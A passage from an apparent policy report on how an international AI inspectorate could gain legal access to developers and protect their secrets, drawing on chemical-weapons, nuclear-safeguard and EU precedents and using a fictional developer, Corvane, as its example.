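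The company can end any of these arrangements, and the home state can block them, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in September. METR's position is safer than a foreign body's would be, because it is an American organisation working in America. An order like June's ban on foreign nationals would shut out most of an international inspectorate's staff, even if Anthropic had already let them work in its offices.

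### What could support an inspectorate in each country

Because states are sovereign, inspectors need a state's agreement to enter a firm against its will, but this does not mean the state has to handle each request. Once a country's law gives an inspectorate a right of access, the firm can file reports with the inspectorate and answer its questions directly, and the government need only step in when someone refuses.

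In the United States, only one of the three supports, a law passed by Congress, is likely to last through a serious dispute. The 1998 Act could serve as a model for routine visits to declared data centres, with warrants available on proof that the inspectorate had followed the agreed procedure. Lawmakers should narrow the president's power to refuse inspections. They could require the president to notify the inspectorate of a refusal within a day and offer another way to answer its question, as states must try to do under the nuclear Additional Protocol.

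Passing such a law would be slow even with a president who supported it. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and the implementing Act followed in October 1998.

While waiting for a treaty, an international inspectorate could get some access by consent. If Washington did not object, it could ask to join METR at Anthropic, where it would learn which records it needed before anyone drafted its legal powers. It would see nothing at firms that declined. Market pressure would probably achieve least, since the United States has shown that it will retaliate.

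In China, an international body's access to firms depends on an agreement with the government. A developer's consent is of little use on its own while Article 36 applies, and a company would be unwise to rely on a narrow reading of that article. Market access could help persuade Beijing to sign, as it did with the audit firms, particularly if the threat was to withhold something the government wanted, such as advanced chips. Once China had agreed, its firms would probably comply quickly. If the government later changed its mind, a Chinese court would be very unlikely to order a company to admit the inspectors.

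An American court might order that inspectors be admitted, but not if the president had used a lawful exception. Either government's main reason to keep admitting inspectors would therefore be that the other would otherwise shut them out in return.

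## Which route better protects company secrets

Once governments agree to admit inspectors, companies will want to know what information inspectors could take and who else would see it. An inspection of Corvane, the fictional developer, could expose at least six kinds of information.

| Information | How inspectors might come across it | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Repeating part of a training run from a saved copy | Rival developers, foreign armed forces and criminals, who could run the model themselves |
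| Training methods | Reading code, settings and the records of failed experiments | Other developers, including those in Corvane's own country |
| Training data | Checking which data a declared run used | Rivals, and copyright owners who might sue |
| Customer information | Separating customer use from hidden training | Competitors' sales teams, and intelligence services looking for government users |
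| Security weaknesses | Examining networks and access controls | Anyone planning to steal the rest |
| Computing capacity and timetable | Counting chips and chip-hours | Investors, rivals and military planners |

Inspectors need few company secrets to check the size of a training run. They have to know how many chips Corvane used, for how long, and which jobs were training. They don't need customers' names, and they need the model's weights only if they want to repeat part of the run or examine the finished model closely. An agreement that only limits computation would therefore put fewer secrets at risk than one that has inspectors test the models.

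Corvane's government may have its own secrets in the same building. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that the same chips can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who measures a training run could learn which facilities support national security work. When officials ask inspectors to stay out of a room, they may be protecting the firm's secrets, the government's or both.

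### Counting who holds the information

| Holder | What it sees on the state-routed path | What it sees on the direct path | How it might misuse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane's national authority | Everything Corvane files, and what inspectors see if officials accompany them | Perhaps a copy of the notification, and the final report | Help a domestic rival or the intelligence services |
| The inspectorate | What the authority forwards, and what inspectors see | Everything Corvane files, and what inspectors see | An employee could inform his own government, or hackers could steal the files |
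| A second state where Corvane rents chips | Records of the rented chips | The final report | Help its own developers |
| Other member states | Whatever the inspectorate distributes | The same | Pass it to their own firms |

State-routed verification gives the national authority a nearly full set of Corvane's papers, in addition to the set the inspectorate holds. The mixed arrangement, in which Corvane notifies both bodies at once, saves time, but both sets exist from the first day.

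The other member states could matter more than either. If each holder independently had a 1% chance of leaking Corvane's information in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* holders would be

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each body holding a firm's secrets independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 1% with the inspectorate alone, 2% if the national authority also held the information, and 86% if the inspectorate shared everything with 193 member states. The 1% is invented, and most member states would receive much less detail than the inspectorate. Even so, a firm should probably worry less about its own government having the information than about how much the inspectorate sends to other governments.

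The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to routinely give members each other's declarations, so that they can satisfy themselves that everyone is complying. To protect classified papers in transit, members and the OPCW have traditionally exchanged them by diplomatic pouch, which can cause delays, according to OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025).

A national authority can protect a firm from foreign inspectors in ways the firm could not manage alone. It can refuse entry to particular inspectors, dispute what the team needs to see, and prosecute officials who leak. However, a government that buys a rival developer's models, or runs its own AI programme, could use the firm's records to help that rival or programme. Its officials might also leave to work for a rival.

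How much secrecy a firm loses by reporting to its government depends on what the government can already demand. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would expose little that officials could not get anyway. An American developer would probably give up more. A firm renting chips abroad may be worst off, because the host country's authority has no reason to protect it and may have its own companies to promote.

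### How chemical inspectors protect a plant's secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, published by OPCW, is based on the principle that inspectors should collect as little information as possible. They may not record incidental information that has no bearing on compliance, and their reports may contain only relevant facts. Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force until five years after they leave. A government receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

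In its confidentiality policy, OPCW (2019) uses three levels of classification:

| Level | Effect of an unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished technical information about production |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

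The state chooses the classification level for information it provides. If it discloses something sensitive during an inspection without choosing a level, inspectors must treat the information as Highly Protected. The OPCW cannot lower the level without the state's written consent, and the classification does not expire unless the state sets a date.

A document's level determines how people must handle it but doesn't by itself determine who may see it. If a government marks a declaration as Highly Protected, the other members still receive the data that the treaty entitles them to. An AI agreement that copied the three levels would also have to specify which states could see what. Otherwise, 193 states might be able to read Corvane's most secret filing.

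Inspectors can read the most sensitive papers, such as process diagrams and customer lists, at the plant, where the company can keep them locked up. The UK National Authority tells firms that under managed access they can also cover equipment, log off computers unrelated to the inspection, and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. Firms can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet from many and see only that.

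A firm that hides something must still answer the inspectors' question. In a challenge inspection, for example, the government might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The British guide warns firms against routinely restricting access in these ways, because it arouses suspicion and leads to more questions. That would be a problem for AI developers, since nearly everything in a training cluster's records is confidential.

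Governments can also object to particular inspectors before the OPCW announces a visit, without giving a reason. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council. Firms cannot object themselves, so a firm that suspected an inspector of ties to a competitor would have to persuade its government to do so. The right to object is therefore an advantage of state routing for firms on good terms with their government.

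British officials protect company secrets throughout an inspection. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, usually accompany the inspectors. The company and the officials can ask for changes if the draft report contains sensitive business information. Before the inspectors leave, officials check that the team has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the company's consent.

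A defence scientist in the escort probably poses little danger to an ordinary chemical plant's secrets. At an AI firm, the equivalent escort might come from an agency that builds or buys models, and would see everything the inspectors saw. Corvane could reasonably ask that escorts sign the same secrecy agreements as the inspectors and be barred from working for a developer for some time afterwards.

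If a breach involves both a state and the OPCW, a special commission considers the dispute. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, said its members would practise conciliation and arbitration on an invented case, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration. There is no public record of the commission deciding a real case. A company cannot bring a case itself, so it would depend on its government to complain.

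### Nuclear and European rules

The IAEA has to protect commercial and industrial secrets too, and two provisions in its model safeguards agreement would suit AI particularly well. If a state regards a plant's design as especially sensitive, the Agency must be prepared to examine the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. The state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a secret process step, so that inspectors measure the material entering and leaving without studying what happens inside. At Corvane, inspectors could measure the electricity, chip-hours and data traffic of a sealed hall without reading any code.

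Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, show how inspectors can enter a secret area without learning most of its secrets. In the early 1980s the countries with this technology agreed with the Agency and Euratom on short, unannounced visits to the halls where the centrifuges spin. Inspectors must be let in within two hours of asking. They look for changes, such as altered pipework, that would suggest someone was making bomb-grade uranium, and they don't need to see inside the machines. AI inspectors might likewise check the cables between groups of chips with the screens in the hall turned off.

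In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 84 of the Digital Services Act places a similar duty of professional secrecy on officials and on outside auditors and experts.

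These duties stop officials from telling a competitor what they have learned, but the Commission can still use the information to fine the company. A chemical inspector who sees evidence of a tax offence is not even allowed to write it down. A firm can more easily be open with an inspectorate whose task is narrow, which is an argument against having one body both check an AI agreement and hold wider powers to regulate the industry.

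### Spies, hackers and leaks

The most damaging precedent comes from Iraq. The UN Special Commission, which oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War, borrowed experts and equipment from member governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, accused Washington of using the inspections for its own purposes. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years and could now cite these reports as evidence.

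Later that year the UN Security Council replaced the commission with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Many people who understand large training runs work in the United States or China, so an AI inspectorate would have to hire some inspectors that one side distrusted.

Governments also attack inspectorates from outside. On 13 April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment inside for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and an attack at Douma in Syria. Those investigations were a more likely target than any company's files, but a successful break-in might have exposed both.

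The threat to the OPCW has continued. An intruder got into its headquarters in December 2021, and its annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) describes sophisticated cyberattacks on particular staff members. The report estimates that the remaining work on physical security will cost €6 million. It also shows that member states' errors in handling confidential information fell from 25 to 10 after training for national authorities, though it is unclear from the report whether any involved a firm. An inspectorate that held training records from the leading AI developers would attract far more determined attackers than one holding chemical declarations.

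The clearest proven leak came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019, a group critical of Western accounts of the Syrian war published an internal OPCW engineering assessment of the Douma attack on its website. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) covered breaches by two former inspectors, which the investigators called serious and "deliberate and premeditated", according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. The documents concerned an alleged war crime and exposed no company's secrets.

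There is no publicly documented case of an OPCW or IAEA inspector leaking a firm's trade secrets. After almost 30 years of chemical inspections and more than 50 of nuclear safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that is fairly good evidence that their confidentiality rules protect industrial information. It isn't conclusive, because a firm might not notice a leak or might keep quiet about one.

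Regulators that deal directly with companies have a worse record. In 1984 the European Commission gave documents it had obtained from the Dutch chemical group AKZO to a small British company, AKZO's rival in a competition case. AKZO found out afterwards, and in 1986 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision to share them because AKZO had had no chance to challenge it in court first. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. They had copied documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid-19 vaccine, and some of the documents appeared online the following month.

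National regulators have also failed to protect company secrets. In 2016 hackers broke into the American stock market regulator's filing system, and traders profited from companies' unpublished results. How well these regulators have protected secrets probably depends more on how much valuable information they hold than on how it reaches them.

Fear of leaks can help defeat an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added one, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly because it said the protocol would put confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits to their plants. As the War on the Rocks article notes, the negotiators also disagreed about defence research and export controls, so industry was only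 one cause of the failure.

American chemical companies, by contrast, helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and campaigned for the Senate to approve the treaty. They stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. An AI agreement that let only members' companies buy advanced chips would give developers a similar reason to accept inspectors. Without some such benefit, developers would have good reason to resist inspections, as the drug companies did.

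### Whether AI secrets are different

Someone who stole Corvane's weights could run the model the same day on rented chips, whereas someone who steals a blueprint still has to build a factory. After the metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied uranium centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, Pakistan needed years to get the centrifuges working.

The theft could also be quick. If Corvane's model had a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the file would be one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transmit it in about 13 minutes.

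Outsiders with permission to use a model have leaked its weights before, and the developers could not undo the leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

Such a theft could also harm people outside the firm. If Corvane's model were good at breaking into computers, a leak from the inspectorate would spread the ability that the agreement was meant to contain. Nuclear inspections raise a similar concern, so the Additional Protocol lets states restrict inspectors' access to protect both commercial secrets and information that would help someone build a weapon.

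Biotechnology, however, had the copying problem before AI did. A drug company's production strain, a microbe bred to make a particular substance, can be regrown from a tiny sample, though a thief would still need equipment and skill to grow the strain and make the drug. Biotechnology is also the industry where governments failed to agree on inspections, which should worry supporters of an AI inspectorate.

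Weights also lose value quickly as better models appear, and Corvane already trusts its own engineers, and perhaps a cloud company, with them. Several hundred employees have access, so adding six inspectors would raise the risk only slightly, unless the inspectors were much more likely to be spies. A hostile government might well try to place a spy on the team, so the small number of inspectors should not reassure Corvane very much.

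Weights are easier to protect than most secrets because they are so large. If inspectors could send their headquarters only one 10-kilobyte report a day, about five pages of text, sending a terabyte of weights would take roughly 270,000 years. Inspectors would keep their right to report in code, and Corvane would not need to read the reports to know that they could not contain its model.

Training methods, by contrast, can be easy to remember. An engineer may have found a way to halve the cost of a run by changing the order of the data, and an inspector who understood a one-sentence description of it would take the idea home whatever happened to his laptop. A former inspector taking a job with a competitor and remembering what he saw is therefore probably a more realistic risk than the familiar one of a foreign inspector stealing a model.

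### Keeping the evidence on site

The chemical and nuclear rules that leave sensitive papers at the plant would protect model weights well. Corvane could give inspectors a locked room where they could examine records on computers with no outside connection. The inspectors would need their own seals on the room, as chemical inspectors have, so that Corvane could not alter the machines overnight.

The method works less well when inspectors want to repeat some of the training, because they need trustworthy chips as well as the firm's snapshots and code. Sending the snapshots and code to a shared facility abroad would give another organisation a copy, and Congress might forbid it, as it has forbidden sending chemical samples abroad. Inspectors could avoid this by repeating the training in a sealed part of Corvane's own data centre, but then they would have to be sure that Corvane had not tampered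 with the chips.

A ban on copies protects documents and files, and officials can enforce it by checking equipment at the door. But if another state disputes the findings a year later, the inspectorate will have nothing to re-examine except what Corvane still keeps. As a compromise, the inspectorate could take away the fingerprints described earlier and leave the records behind.

Inspectors could go further and answer only "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether Corvane finished the required test before 2 January or whether any run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. They could use the proofs that reveal little for some of these checks. Each answer contains one bit of information, compared with about eight trillion bits in the weights.

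An inspector who can choose questions freely can still learn a great deal. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from 2^20, or about a million, so an inspector who chose each question after hearing the last answer might work out a secret setting in an afternoon. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and let Corvane refuse any others. This rules out the follow-up questions that make direct contact valuable.

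Short answers also require a lot of trust from the other members. If the inspectorate reports only that an American developer has complied, Chinese officials have to trust people they cannot question and evidence they cannot see. The OPCW partly solves this problem by putting information into a less sensitive form before it leaves the organisation. Inspectors could start with yes-or-no answers and then move to totals. One or two inspectors acceptable to both sides would read the original records in the locked room only if these did not settle the matter. Chemical inspections already allow a similar restriction, since a state can limit part of a site to individual inspectors in exceptional cases.

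### Who pays for a leak

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for its employees' breaches of confidentiality. Inspectors also have immunity from national courts, though the Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive the immunity. In 1995, before the treaty took effect, an expert group of the OPCW Preparatory Commission was discussing how states might prosecute an inspector after a waiver.

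A prison sentence for an inspector would not compensate the firm. Corvane's 100-day run uses 120 million chip-hours, so the computation alone would cost $240 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The OPCW's annual budget is less than €100 million. An AI inspectorate with a similar budget could not pay for one stolen model, so its promise to compensate firms would be worthless without insurance or money from its members.

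Governments can fill this gap. Britain makes it a crime to disclose, without authorisation, information obtained under its Chemical Weapons Act. The American Act of 1998 lets a company claim compensation from the US government for harm that OPCW inspectors cause, and provides for sanctions against foreign firms and governments that help cause a leak. The company can then sue a defendant able to pay, in a court it knows, but it must still persuade its own government to pursue whoever received the secret.

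The EU shows that a supervisor with direct powers can also be liable. Its main treaty requires it to compensate for damage caused by its institutions or staff. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission partly responsible for the losses of Stanley Adams, who had given it documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had not taken enough care to stop the company from identifying him, and the Swiss authorities had arrested him. His case is also a warning for AI whistleblowers, because exposing their names may be more dangerous than leaking any other secret an inspectorate keeps.

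The state-routed path therefore offers better protection to a firm that trusts its government, because the government can refuse some inspectors, escort the others and compensate the firm for their mistakes. A firm that fears its government would do better with the direct path, which gives officials much less of its information. But the government could provide most of its help without reading the firm's papers, including training records. Officials could still object to an inspector, wait outside the locked room and compensate the firm for a leak.

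Compensation still requires proof of where a leak came from, and the inspectorate and the national authority would probably each blame the other or the firm's own staff. Corvane could give each of them a copy of its explanatory documents with slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. It could not do this with signed records, because the copies have to match.
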